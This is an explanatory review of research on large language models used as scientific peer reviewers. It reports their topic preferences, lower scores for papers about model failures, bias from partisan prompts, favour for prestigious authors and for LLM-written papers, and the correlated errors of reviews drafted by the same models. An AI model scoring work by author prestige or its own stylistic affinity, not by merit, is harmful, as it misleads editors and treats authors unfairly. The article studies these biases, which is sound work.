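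One of the group's earlier studies suggests that LLMs might exaggerate the experts' preferences. In clinical medicine, it compared GPT-4o mini's scores with the average expert score of each author's department. Relative to these averages, the model favoured theoretical biology, such as genetics, over clinical studies with patients. However, a department's average is a crude measure of one article's quality, because strong departments also publish weak papers. The difference could also arise if strong departments do more clinical work.

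The same model gave lower scores to surveys in tourism research and to work on students and libraries in library science. Tourism papers with theories or advanced statistics scored higher, and the pattern matched the articles' citation rates. Neither study compared the model's scores with human scores, so they mainly show that the low scores for surveys and work on students also occur outside medicine.

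Thelwall sees a risk that LLM-assisted hiring and funding would gradually produce fewer survey researchers and more virologists. Researchers who learned of the preference might also abandon surveys to protect their scores.

### Robotics over learning theory

Machine learning conferences allow a more direct comparison, because human reviewers have scored the same papers. In *From Replication to Redesign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini repeatedly choose the better of two papers from a set of 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024. They used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a ranking, then accepted the top 31%, the same share that the conference had accepted.

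| Research area | Accepted by human reviewers | Accepted by the GPT-4o mini ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics and autonomy | 32% | 56% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| Optimisation | 31% | 12% |
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |

The model favoured applied work much more than the human reviewers did, and theory much less. Some of the gap in learning theory may come from the human reviewers. They accepted 50% of these papers, 19 percentage points above the conference's average, while the model accepted 12%, 19 points below the average. Learning theory papers may be better than average, or their reviewers may be more lenient. For robotics and optimisation, human acceptance was close to average, so nearly all of the gap comes from the model.

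Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may prefer work with obvious uses because the web text they train on is full of practical content. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, may also have been unable to follow difficult mathematics. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so if this was the cause, repeating the experiment with a current model should show a smaller gap.

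The prompt is a third possible cause. The researchers told the model to focus on "novelty, significance, clarity, methodology, and practical implications", and the last of these probably helps a robotics paper more than a proof about learning algorithms. They also extracted the text from PDFs, which may have damaged equations. Either problem would be easier to fix than a preference learned in training.

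The applied papers were not obviously bad choices. With no constraint on research area, the papers accepted by the ranking averaged 20.0 citations, against 19.4 for those that people accepted. When Zhang and colleagues made the ranking match the human mix of research areas, the average was 19.0. But citations are a weak check, because research areas differ in size and in how much they cite.

A later simulation had a similar result. *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, an abstract for an August 2026 conference, describes simulated review panels with different proportions of human and LLM reviewers, built from the records of a major computer science conference. As the LLM share rose, the panels accepted more papers on applications and fewer foundational and critical ones. This suggests that the mix of topics starts to shift even at conferences where LLMs write only some of the reviews.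 The abstract gives no figures, so the shift could be large or barely noticeable.

Newer models have not been tested in the same way, but comparisons of scores give some indication of their preferences. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's ratings were closer to human ones for papers on applications than for papers on theory or social impact. They suggest that LLMs can't reliably check subtle proofs, and that judging social impact depends on values as well as technical correctness. Weaker agreement doesn't necessarily mean lower scores, since a model's ratings can be higher or lower than human ones.

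*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers and broke down the ICLR 2025 results by area. Most models scored papers higher than people did. The inflation was often largest for machine learning systems, causal reasoning and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. It was smaller or varied more between models for neuroscience, reinforcement learning, and AI safety and fairness. The sample had about 300 papers across some 20 areas, or only about 15 per area, so a few unusual papers could change how the areas rank.

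### Papers about failures

The simulation's finding about critical work seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result that GPT-4o mini favoured "societal considerations". The categories may explain the difference, because "societal considerations" can include both a paper that proposes a fairer algorithm and a paper that only shows an existing algorithm to be unfair, and only the second is critical.

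In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues compared papers about failures, risks and limitations with method papers that had the same human score. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the critical papers an average of 0.475 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 lower. The problem therefore extends beyond GPT-4o mini's generation to recent models.

Noise in the human scores could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. By the earlier estimate, noise would produce a gap of 0.475 only if papers about failures were almost two points worse than method papers to begin with. That seems unlikely, although the groups were small because the simulation used only 100 human-written papers.

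Revision did not help much. The researchers had an LLM revise low-scoring papers up to five times in response to the LLM reviews. The papers that still scored low were mostly about model failures, bias or attacks on models. GPT-5.5's average score for them fell from 5.00 to 4.75. Human reviewers had given these papers averages between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several. The matched comparison is better evidence, because selecting the papers that still scored low made a lack of improvement more likely.

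The wording of a paper may matter as much as its subject. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in the abstract got lower scores. Among LLM-written papers, scores rose with the number of negative keywords, and the abstracts kept a positive tone throughout. An author who exposes a failure might therefore score higher by describing it as an opportunity. These are only correlations, and nobody has tested the effect by rewriting the same paper in both tones.

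### What LLM reviewers criticise

Reviewers can also favour a type of research through the criticisms they make of it. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 1,920 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with reviews by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. "Theoretical" was the most common keyword in all three models' reviews but only the fifth most common in human reviews, where "methods" came first. "Algorithm" and "baseline" made the top 15 only in human reviews. The researchers conclude that LLMs overemphasise theory and undervalue methods and experiments.

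A word count is not enough to support that conclusion. "Strong theoretical contribution" and "lacks theoretical analysis" each count as one mention of theory, so a model could mention theory often and still score theory papers low, as GPT-4o mini's ranking did. There is also little sign that GPT-4o neglected experiments, since its second and third most common keywords were "datasets" and "experimental".

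Chen and colleagues also compared the topics of papers that people and models rated 7 or higher. LLMs and reinforcement learning were prominent in both groups. People's top topics also included natural language processing, while the models' included representation learning and in-context learning (how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt). The models gave high scores more often, so their list covers a broader set of papers, and the differences between the lists are therefore weak evidence of a preference. The comparison also covered only machine learning papers.

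Studies that sort whole criticisms are more informative. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li and colleagues assigned every weakness in a review to one of six categories. Nearly all of the models commented less than people did on clarity, such as whether an argument was hard to follow. Clarity's share of the weaknesses was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 and 20 points lower for GPT-5-mini. Several models criticised reproducibility more than people did, by 10 points in GPT-5-mini's case, complaining that papers lacked the details needed to repeat the work.

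*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) grouped the weaknesses that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 found in 300 ICLR 2026 papers. The models more often complained of missing comparisons with baselines, the earlier methods a new one should beat, while human reviewers more often raised computing costs. This seems to contradict the PeerCheck word list, where "baseline" was a top keyword only for human reviewers. However, the models in the two studies are a generation apart, and a reviewer can ask for more comparisons without using that word.

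Requests for more baselines and more detail are more useful for a paper that reports a new system and its test results than for one whose main contribution is an argument. Nesseler (2026), in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, describes a possible example. As guest editor for a journal, Nesseler received a paper with solid statistics and a less certain theoretical foundation, and recruited two reviewers for their knowledge of the theory. Both recommended rejection. One wrote almost entirely about method, including the power analysis (whether the sample was large enough) and the choice of statistical model. The other mentioned theory but also concentrated on the statistics. Both asked for more discussion of ethics, although the paper already had a full paragraph on it.

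Nesseler suspected that AI had written much of both reports and stepped down from the paper instead of rejecting it. Nobody confirmed the suspicion, and human experts can also fixate on statistics, so the case only illustrates what an editor would lose if reviewers chosen for their theoretical knowledge sent back an LLM's comments on method.

### Instructions that take sides

A prompt can introduce a preference even when the model has none. Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2026) tested this in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, using sociology, where some schools of thought reject one another's work. For example, positivists hold that science can measure social facts objectively, while interpretivists hold that there is no neutral standpoint from which to measure them.

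The researchers asked ChatGPT for eight pairs of rival schools and for database searches to find articles from each school. They collected 1,490 articles. GPT-4o mini then scored every title and abstract on the UK's criteria under five different instructions. One was neutral, and the other four told the model to follow either the article's own school or the rival school, with or without opposing the other. The model scored each article five times under each instruction.

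Under the neutral instruction, articles from the two schools in a pair usually got similar scores. Telling the model to follow the article's own school changed the scores little. For 14 of the 16 schools, the average score was lowest when the model was told to follow the rival school and oppose the article's own. The prompt therefore lowered scores for opposing schools much more than it raised them for allied ones.

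Letting ChatGPT define the schools and write the searches was a weakness. When one of the researchers sorted 200 of the articles without seeing their labels, only 66% fitted the school they were supposed to represent. The team ran a second study with five better-defined pairs, hand-checked searches and 3,940 articles. In a similar check, 87% fitted. The new prompts were also subtler, describing a school's beliefs without naming it and telling the model to "attach less value" to the rival's beliefs instead of opposing them.

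For seven of the ten schools, articles again got their lowest average score when the model was instructed to favour the rival school and devalue the article's own. The drop was statistically significant for six of the seven. Scores fell most for interpretivist articles, when the model took the positivist position. Scores for Marxist and materialist feminist articles did not fall under their rivals' instructions, and the researchers don't know why.

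The study covers one field and one small model. Its deliberately partisan prompts show that instructions can create a bias, not that the model already had one. But a reviewer could introduce a similar bias by accident. If she tells an LLM that she values objective measurement and asks it to assess a study based on interviews with midwives, her description of herself may lower the score. An editor would struggle to notice, because the researchers found no report that justified a low score by saying the article belonged to the wrong school of thought.

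Thelwall and colleagues recommend prompts that are neutral between schools of thought unless there is a clear reason otherwise, and warn most strongly against wording that devalues other approaches. A single criterion can do this. For example, interview research will look weak if the prompt defines rigour as reproducibility and the removal of subjectivity. The UK's guidance leaves room to judge such work by whether its interpretation is coherent and whether the researchers reflect on their own influence on the results.

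## Do novelty, author prestige and writing style sway an LLM reviewer?

Author prestige sways LLM reviewers, at least the models from 2024 and early 2025 that researchers have audited. The same paper tends to score slightly higher when it lists a famous university. LLMs of that period praised papers for novelty but rarely criticised them for lacking it, though several newer models are closer to human reviewers in this. The evidence on writing style conflicts. LLM reviewers in a simulation preferred papers that an LLM had written, but a study of real conference reviews found general leniency toward weak papers and little or no extra favour for LLM-aided ones.

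### Novelty as praise

Neglect of novelty is hard to see in a single review, because every criticism in it may be sound, but it shows up when researchers compare the topics of many reviews. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared eight LLMs with human experts on nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. They took the experts' points from the area chairs' summaries and filled in detail from the individual reviews. An LLM then labelled each point by the part of the paper it concerned and by the quality at issue, such as validity, clarity, novelty or impact. For the X-ray paper, a complaint about repeated patients would concern the validity of the experiments, and "an earlier system already did this" would concern the novelty of the method.

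The eight models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, concentrated on validity, while the experts spread their points more evenly over validity, novelty and clarity. All eight praised papers for novelty but rarely criticised them for lacking it. Even at this coarse level, the best model's labels matched the experts' poorly, with an F1 score of 0.37 (1 is a perfect match).

The design may exaggerate the gap a little. Area chairs keep the points that weighed on the decision, so they may drop a minor complaint about validity and keep a serious one about novelty. The LLMs' lists were not filtered this way. The sample also has no accepted papers, because their public versions include revisions made after review.

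A plausible reason for this pattern is that an LLM can praise a paper's novelty from the introduction alone, where the authors explain what is new. To criticise the novelty, it needs to know a particular earlier paper, which it has to recall from its training if it reads only the PDF.

LLM reviewers that rarely criticise novelty may still weigh it in their scores. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) had four LLMs rate economics papers for a top journal and also rate their originality, rigour, scope and impact. For all four, originality and impact were among the strongest predictors of the overall rating. This doesn't prove that originality drove the rating, since a model that favours a paper for other reasons may rate it highly on everything. One, Llama 3.3 70B, gave nearly the same originality scores to papers from journals of very different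 rank.

### Newer models differ from one another

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) repeated the labelling exercise with newer models and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's mix of criticisms was from the human mix. The divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all the qualities, where *p* is the share of human criticisms about a quality and *q* is the model's share. It is 0 when the mixes are identical. If people split their criticisms 50/25/25 between validity, clarity and novelty, a model that splits them 70/15/15 has a divergence of about 0.09, and one that splits them 90/5/5 has a divergence of about 0.51.

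| Model | Distance from the human mix of criticisms |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.491 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.171 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.090 |

GPT-5.1 still put validity ahead of novelty, much like the models in the 2025 study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were far closer to people. Instructions probably matter as well as the model. Teo and colleagues also tested older reviewing programs that all ran on versions of GPT, and their scores ranged from 0.056 to 0.432. The lowest score was closer to people than that of any model in the table.

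Li and colleagues also found differences between models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, which separated the novelty of a paper's problem from the novelty of its method. Compared with human reviewers, Llama 3.3 70B gave 21 percentage points more of its praise to new problems and 16 points less to new methods. GPT-4o mini had a similar skew, while the Gemini models were within about one point of human reviewers on new problems. Some models might therefore give a researcher less credit than others would for solving an old problem in a new way.

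Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared criticisms made by people and models and found 14 recurring themes, two of which concerned limited novelty. Recent models therefore do criticize papers for lacking novelty.

It is harder to establish whether LLM reviewers judge novelty correctly. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extracted the novelty claims from reviews of 600 papers and searched for earlier work that would support or contradict them. It compared human reviews with those of five automated reviewing systems. SEA called the work novel in 83% of its claims, compared with 62% for human reviewers. DeepReview, the only one of the five systems that searched the literature, did so in 41%. Access to earlier papers may make a system more sceptical, but one system is weak evidence for that.

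SEA got the highest score for how well the literature supported its claims, but this is weak evidence of good judgement. The test counts "this is novel" as supported whenever the search finds nothing similar, which favours praise. The search recovered only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited and found enough evidence to judge only 17% of the claims. Phan and colleagues also report that the novelty ranking was unstable when they removed invalid claims.

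The 2025 finding therefore still fits GPT-5.1 but no longer describes LLMs as a group, because several other models criticise papers for roughly the same kinds of things as human reviewers do. There is much less evidence that any of these models can tell a new idea from an old one.

### Universities, names and publication records

Author details are easier to test, because a counterfactual audit can change them and leave the rest of the paper the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues attributed each of 252 ICLR papers to authors at eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua University, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and Savannah State University. All nine models more often gave the higher score to the version attributed to the highly ranked institution. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored that version higher in 27% of comparisons on rejected papers and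 lower in 8%, and the rest were ties.

To see whether this could change decisions, the researchers had four of the models score the papers without any author details and set a cut-off based on ICLR's acceptance rate. They then added the details and counted the papers that crossed the cut-off.

| Model | Accepted papers that fell below: higher-ranked institution | Accepted papers that fell below: lower-ranked institution | Rejected papers that rose above: higher-ranked institution | Rejected papers that rose above: lower-ranked institution |
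|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 19.0% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

Adding an author from a highly ranked institution lifted two to seven percentage points more of the rejected papers above the cut-off than adding one from a lower-ranked institution. That difference is the effect of prestige, and it is much smaller than the share of papers lifted with either kind of institution. QwQ, for instance, lifted 21.4% of rejected papers when the author came from a highly ranked institution and 17.5% when the author came from a lower-ranked one. Most of that movement comes from adding any author, or from unstable scores near the cut-off.

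Career stage and publication record had effects in the same direction. On accepted papers, four of the models scored a senior researcher above an undergraduate in more than a quarter of comparisons. An author with 100 publications at leading venues scored higher than one with none in 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Gender effects were smaller and inconsistent. Mistral Small tended to favour women's names, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite more often favoured men's.

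Some of the reviews gave prestige as a reason. A Gemini review said that the University of Lagos affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and another review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign".

This audit can't fully isolate the effect of prestige. The researchers matched the authors' names to the country of each institution, and half of the lower-ranked institutions are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, while none of the highly ranked ones are. A model that marked down African or Vietnamese authors would produce some of the same results.

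Howell and colleagues avoided this by pairing universities within the same US state, Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. In their simulation, GPT-4o-mini played both editor and reviewer. The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities 1.0% lower on quality, and the reviewer scored them 0.6% lower. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of these papers, compared with 6.7% of those from the more prestigious universities, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

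Race and gender alone changed the scores by 0.3% or less. However, women fared worse relative to men at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, with a difference of 1.6 percentage points in recommendations to reject. This was one of the few results on combinations of author details that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The 402,500 responses make these estimates precise for the ten papers tested, but ten papers are a small sample of science. All ten had already appeared in *PNAS*, a leading journal, so they were far from the threshold for rejection and a small penalty seldom mattered. Howell's team expects the effect to persist, and plausibly to grow, on borderline papers.

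Pataranutaporn and colleagues made 8,910 versions of 330 economics papers. Each paper had 20 versions with different author names, six with different institutions and one with no author details. Half of the names belonged to prominent economists and half were randomly generated. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B rated papers significantly higher when they carried the name of a top male economist or an elite institution than when they were anonymous.

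Author prestige can strongly sway human reviewers. Pataranutaporn's team describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues, who asked 3,300 potential reviewers to assess one finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. When reviewers saw the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when the paper was anonymous and 65.4% when they saw only the lesser-known name. These gaps are far larger than any in Howell's audit, but the comparison isn't fair because Huber's experiment used one unpublished paper and Howell's audit used ten published ones. None of these three audits had people and LLMs judge the same papers under the same names, so they can't establish which is more biased.

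### How a stated score can hide a preference

The audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues found some bias that appeared in the probabilities a model gave to each possible score but not in the score it stated. Rounding alone can cause this difference, as in the earlier example of a model choosing between 6 and 7.

If a famous university affiliation raises the probability of a 7 by 0.1 on every paper, the stated score changes only for papers where that probability starts between 0.4 and 0.5. If the starting probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about one paper in ten gains a full point and the rest gain nothing, so the average gain is still about 0.1 points. Rounding concentrates the bias on a few borderline papers.

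The audit's stated scores also came from a model set to always choose its most probable output. Chatbots usually choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a paper whose probability of a 7 rose from 0.2 to 0.3 would get a 7 in 30% of runs instead of 20%. The preference could therefore affect a reviewer's score even where the audit recorded a tie.

The probabilities can also make a bias look bigger than it is. The audit counted a win whenever two probability-weighted scores differed by at least 0.01, so even the model that favoured highly ranked institutions in 68.6% of these comparisons may have given them only slightly higher scores.

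### When blind review removes the problem

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS use double-blind review, which hides authors' names and universities from reviewers. An LLM can't respond to a university that isn't in the file, so blinding removes the direct effect that these audits measured. Many journals show reviewers the authors' names, and a reviewer who uploads the PDF from one of those journals also gives the names to the LLM.

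Deleting the names may not be enough if the model recognises the paper. In the *PNAS* audit, GPT-4o-mini recognised six of the ten papers until Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. A model that searches the web could also find a preprint, even if its training data predates the paper. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez turned off web search in their study to reduce such leaks, but a model would also need search to find the earlier work against which to judge novelty.

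Blinding is therefore most reliable when the file contains no identifying details, the work hasn't circulated publicly under its authors' names, and the LLM has no web access. If one of these conditions fails, the LLM may recognize an author, but it is uncertain how much harm this does. An LLM that can name an author when asked may not use that knowledge in a review, and Howell's team disguised the papers before measuring bias.

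Telling the model to ignore prestige is a weaker safeguard. Howell's team cites research on other high-stakes decisions where instructions to be fair produced superficial or unstable improvements. Journals that show reviewers the authors' names could still give any official LLM tool an anonymous copy. This is easier than blinding a human expert, who may recognise a colleague's work from the topic alone.

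### Papers written by an LLM

An LLM reviewer might also favour text that resembles its own output, and the familiarity effect in training could explain why. In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues tested this with 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR. For each one, an LLM agent started from the same keywords, searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote a paper, but it predicted the results instead of running the experiments. To keep implausible results from giving the agent's papers an advantage, the researchers capped their reported improvements at those in the matching human paper. Three reviewers, the authors and an area chair, all simulated with the same model, then assessed every paper.

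| Reviewing model | Mean score, human-written | Mean score, LLM-written | Accepted, human-written | Accepted, LLM-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

Modest differences in score came with large differences in acceptance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the LLM-written papers only 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale but accepted about one and a half times as many. The simulation accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6, and many papers must have been close to that threshold.

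Higher scores would be fair if the LLM-written papers were better. To test this, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewers had most favoured the LLM-written paper and had two graduate-level computer scientists judge each pair without knowing which paper was LLM-written. The judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the LLM-written one in 33.3%.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Those percentages are 17 and 10 of 30 judgements, a split that chance alone could easily produce. The 15 pairs were also the most extreme ones, where the LLM reviewers' errors were likely to be largest, so they can't represent all 100. Still, people showed no sign of the models' strong preference on those pairs, which is some evidence of bias.

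Pataranutaporn's team found no uniform preference for AI-written economics papers among the four models they tested. Most rated these papers about the same as, or slightly below, papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of journals, but GPT-4o mini rated them roughly half a point above papers from the top 25 journals on a six-point scale. These figures depend on a large adjustment for length, because the AI-written papers were less than an eighth as long as the average paper in the study.

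Rewording a paper without changing its content also raises AI scores, by about a quarter of a point on average in *LLM-REVal*. Authors would struggle to detect this influence from the reviews, since all 12 models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* criticised writing quality less often than people did.

### Why two studies of LLM-aided papers disagree

Sharma, Joachims and Dean analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real conferences and reached a different conclusion. They attributed most of the apparent favour for LLM-assisted papers to general leniency toward weak papers.

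"LLM paper" means different things in the two studies. In the simulation, an LLM produced everything, including the idea and the results. At the conferences, researchers mostly did the work and an LLM helped with the text. If LLM reviewers respond to LLM prose or to neat, predictable results, they would respond less strongly to a paper with some LLM editing than to one an LLM produced entirely.

The reviewers also differ, because a model alone set every score in the simulation, while a person signed each real review and could override the LLM. Some of the reviewers whom a detector flagged probably used the LLM only for wording. Detector mistakes in either direction would also make flagged and unflagged reviews look more alike and understate any real preference.

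The most important difference between the studies is how they control for paper quality. Sharma's team compared reviews of the same paper, which held quality constant. Li's team matched papers by topic and had no human scores for the LLM-written ones beyond the 15 pairs. If an LLM reviewer overrates weak papers, whoever wrote them, Li's simulation would show a preference for LLM-written papers whenever those were weaker. Sharma's explanation could therefore account for some of Li's result, but that result can't be dismissed, because the simulation used newer models and papers written entirely by LLMs.

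Sharma's and Li's numbers also conflict less than their conclusions do. When Sharma's team compared reviews of the same paper, an extra favour of 0.096 points remained, which could be chance or a small real preference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap in Li's simulation was only 0.14. The measures differ somewhat, since Sharma's is the extra favour relative to other reviews and Li's is a plain difference in scores, but both results are compatible with a slight preference for LLM-written text that matters mainly near the acceptance line.

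Models also differ in how lenient they are toward weak papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected ICLR papers a median score of 4, the same as people did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them a 6. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B scored ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points above human reviewers on average, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points below. A weak paper, whoever wrote it, would gain from a review by Llama 3.3 70B and probably lose from one by GPT-5.4.

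## What happens when many reviews come from the same few models?

Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper partly because different people make different mistakes. If the same model drafts several of the reviews, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the area chair will learn less than from the same number of independent reviews. This may already be happening at ICLR, where reviews of the same paper repeated each other's criticisms much more in the 2027 cycle than in 2026. There is less evidence for the longer-term worry that authors will change their work to suit LLM reviewers and later models will learn from that work.

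### How many reviewers four reviews are worth

Suppose each of *n* reviewers gives a paper a score whose error has variance σ². If the errors are unrelated, the average of the scores has an error variance of σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, because averaging doesn't cancel what the errors have in common. The average is then only as accurate as one from a smaller number of independent reviewers:

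effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between reviewers' errors (ρ) is 0.1, four reviewers count as about 3.1 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.6, and even a hundred reviewers would count as fewer than two.

Human errors are correlated too, for example when a whole field admires the same laboratories, so ρ is not zero without LLMs.

The formula covers errors that vary from paper to paper, but averaging does not reduce a fixed preference that every reviewer shares. Suppose a model scores papers about failures 0.4 points too low. If it drafts one of a paper's four reviews, the average score falls by 0.1, and if it drafts all four, by 0.4. Four human reviewers might each have an equally strong preference, but some would probably lean the other way.

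A bias of 0.4 is smaller than the typical error from luck in human reviewing, but it doesn't average out across papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 1.27 for one reviewer's particular opinion of a paper, which means the average of four human scores is typically off by about 0.56. These errors differ from paper to paper, so over 200 papers about failures they would average out to about 0.04, while the bias would still be 0.4. An unlucky author can submit to another conference and may do better there, but resubmitting won't remove the bias if the next reviewers use the same model.

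Many papers already get more than one AI-generated review. Baumann and colleagues analysed the decisions on 14,174 ICLR 2026 papers. Of these, 8,108 had at least one review that Pangram labelled as fully AI-generated, and at least 1,850 had two or more.

### How alike AI reviews are

Baumann and colleagues used text embeddings to measure how similar reviews were. An embedding model turns each review into a long list of numbers, and texts that discuss similar things in similar language get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and equals 1 if they point the same way. The researchers used it to compare reviews of the same paper, to see whether reviewers repeat one another, and reviews of different papers, to see whether reviewers recycle the same remarks.

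In real ICLR reviews of different papers, the average similarity was 0.486 between fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 between the others. The difference is small. If you picked one pair of reviews from each group, the AI pair would be more similar about 58% of the time. Some of the gap comes from length, because the AI reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424. Among reviews of similar length, the gap was about half as large, at 0.480 against 0.471. Standard summaries and compliments do not explain the original gap, because it grew slightly, to 0.495 against 0.471, when only the weaknesses and questions were compared.

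They also ran a simulation, in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the same conference's papers.

| Comparison | ICLR reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews, different papers | 0.467 | 0.486 |
| Simulation, different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Simulation, same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Simulation, same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |

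The gaps in the simulation are much larger, probably in part because both models worked from a single fixed prompt. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. In a sample of real AI-generated reviews, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8% of them. Conference reviewers use different models and prompts, which seems to remove much of the uniformity.

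The diversity of AI reviews also depends on how the reviewing system is designed. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.43 for panels of human reviewers and 0.01 to 0.02 for models tuned on reviews. The ScholarPeer system, which combines several LLM agents and searches the literature, scored 0.31. A conference that built its own AI reviewer could therefore lose nearly all of the diversity of human panels or keep a good part of it.

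### Similar wording or similar criticisms

Two reviews can sound alike and still find different faults, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, so *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared the criticisms themselves. The LLM GPT-6 Luna listed every problem that each review raised, then grouped the problems that several reviews of the same paper shared. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. If one reviewer of the X-ray paper raises six problems, another raises four, and the confusing diagram is the only problem they share, the overlap is 25%.

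At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews raised about as many problems as before, a little over seven each, but a third review added 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12. Three reviews together raised 19.0 different problems per paper, about one fewer than the 19.9 a year earlier.

LLM text seems to account for part of the change. Gusev used a detector called MELD to flag reviews for LLM text, then compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, since a paper with an obvious flaw will get overlapping reviews whoever writes them. Two flagged reviews overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024 and 2025 and by 4.5 points in 2026 and 2027. Across five journal sources, the gap was 5.4 points.

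To test whether LLM prose merely makes matching criticisms easier to spot, Gusev had an LLM polish pairs of human reviews from before 2023, or rewrite them from an outline of their points. Overlap rose by 0.5 points after polishing and by 0.9 after rewriting, too little to explain the gap. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with the highest detector scores overlapped no more than the rest, apart from a negligible 0.2 points in 2023. This is evidence against the detector simply picking out people who tend to raise common criticisms anyway.

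Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have reworded an LLM's criticisms, which no detector would catch. The comparison also can't show that using an LLM caused the overlap, because reviewers who use one may differ in other ways. Flagged reviews were not necessarily drafted by an LLM either, since MELD flagged 39.5% of the human reviews that an LLM had only polished.

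Overlap can be a good sign. If two reviewers notice that the same patients appear in the training and test sets, the area chair should take the point more seriously. Gusev did not check whether the criticisms were correct, so some of the rise in overlap could come from better models helping more reviewers find the same real flaws. But area chairs usually read agreement as confirmation, and if both reviewers got a point from the same model, the second review does not confirm it, even if it is right.

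### Do AI scores share their errors?

Across ICLR 2026, the scores two human reviewers gave the same paper correlated at only 0.18. In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, the correlation was 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers and 0.49 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A high correlation is not bad in itself, since two excellent judges would agree because both could see how good each paper was. But then they should also agree with human reviewers to a corresponding degree. In the same sample, GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.260 with human scores and Claude's had 0.119. If the quality that human reviewers also perceive were all that linked the two models, the correlation between them would be about

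0.260 × 0.119 / 0.137 ≈ 0.23

where 0.137 is the unrounded correlation between human reviewers. The models' actual correlation is twice that, so they share something that human reviewers don't. On the same assumptions, the correlation between the models' errors is about 0.4, and four reviewers like these would be worth about 1.8 independent ones.

This is a rough estimate from 60 papers, and Claude's correlation with human scores could be due to chance. It also counts any departure from the human reviewers' consensus as an error, so if both models noticed real strengths that people overlooked, some of their shared error would be correct judgment.

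Baumann and colleagues found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did (an AUC of 0.822 against 0.710), which they see as a practical consequence of this agreement. Much of that gap came from the number of reviews, since it shrank by more than half, to 0.798 against 0.751, among the 1,850 papers with at least two human and two AI reviews.

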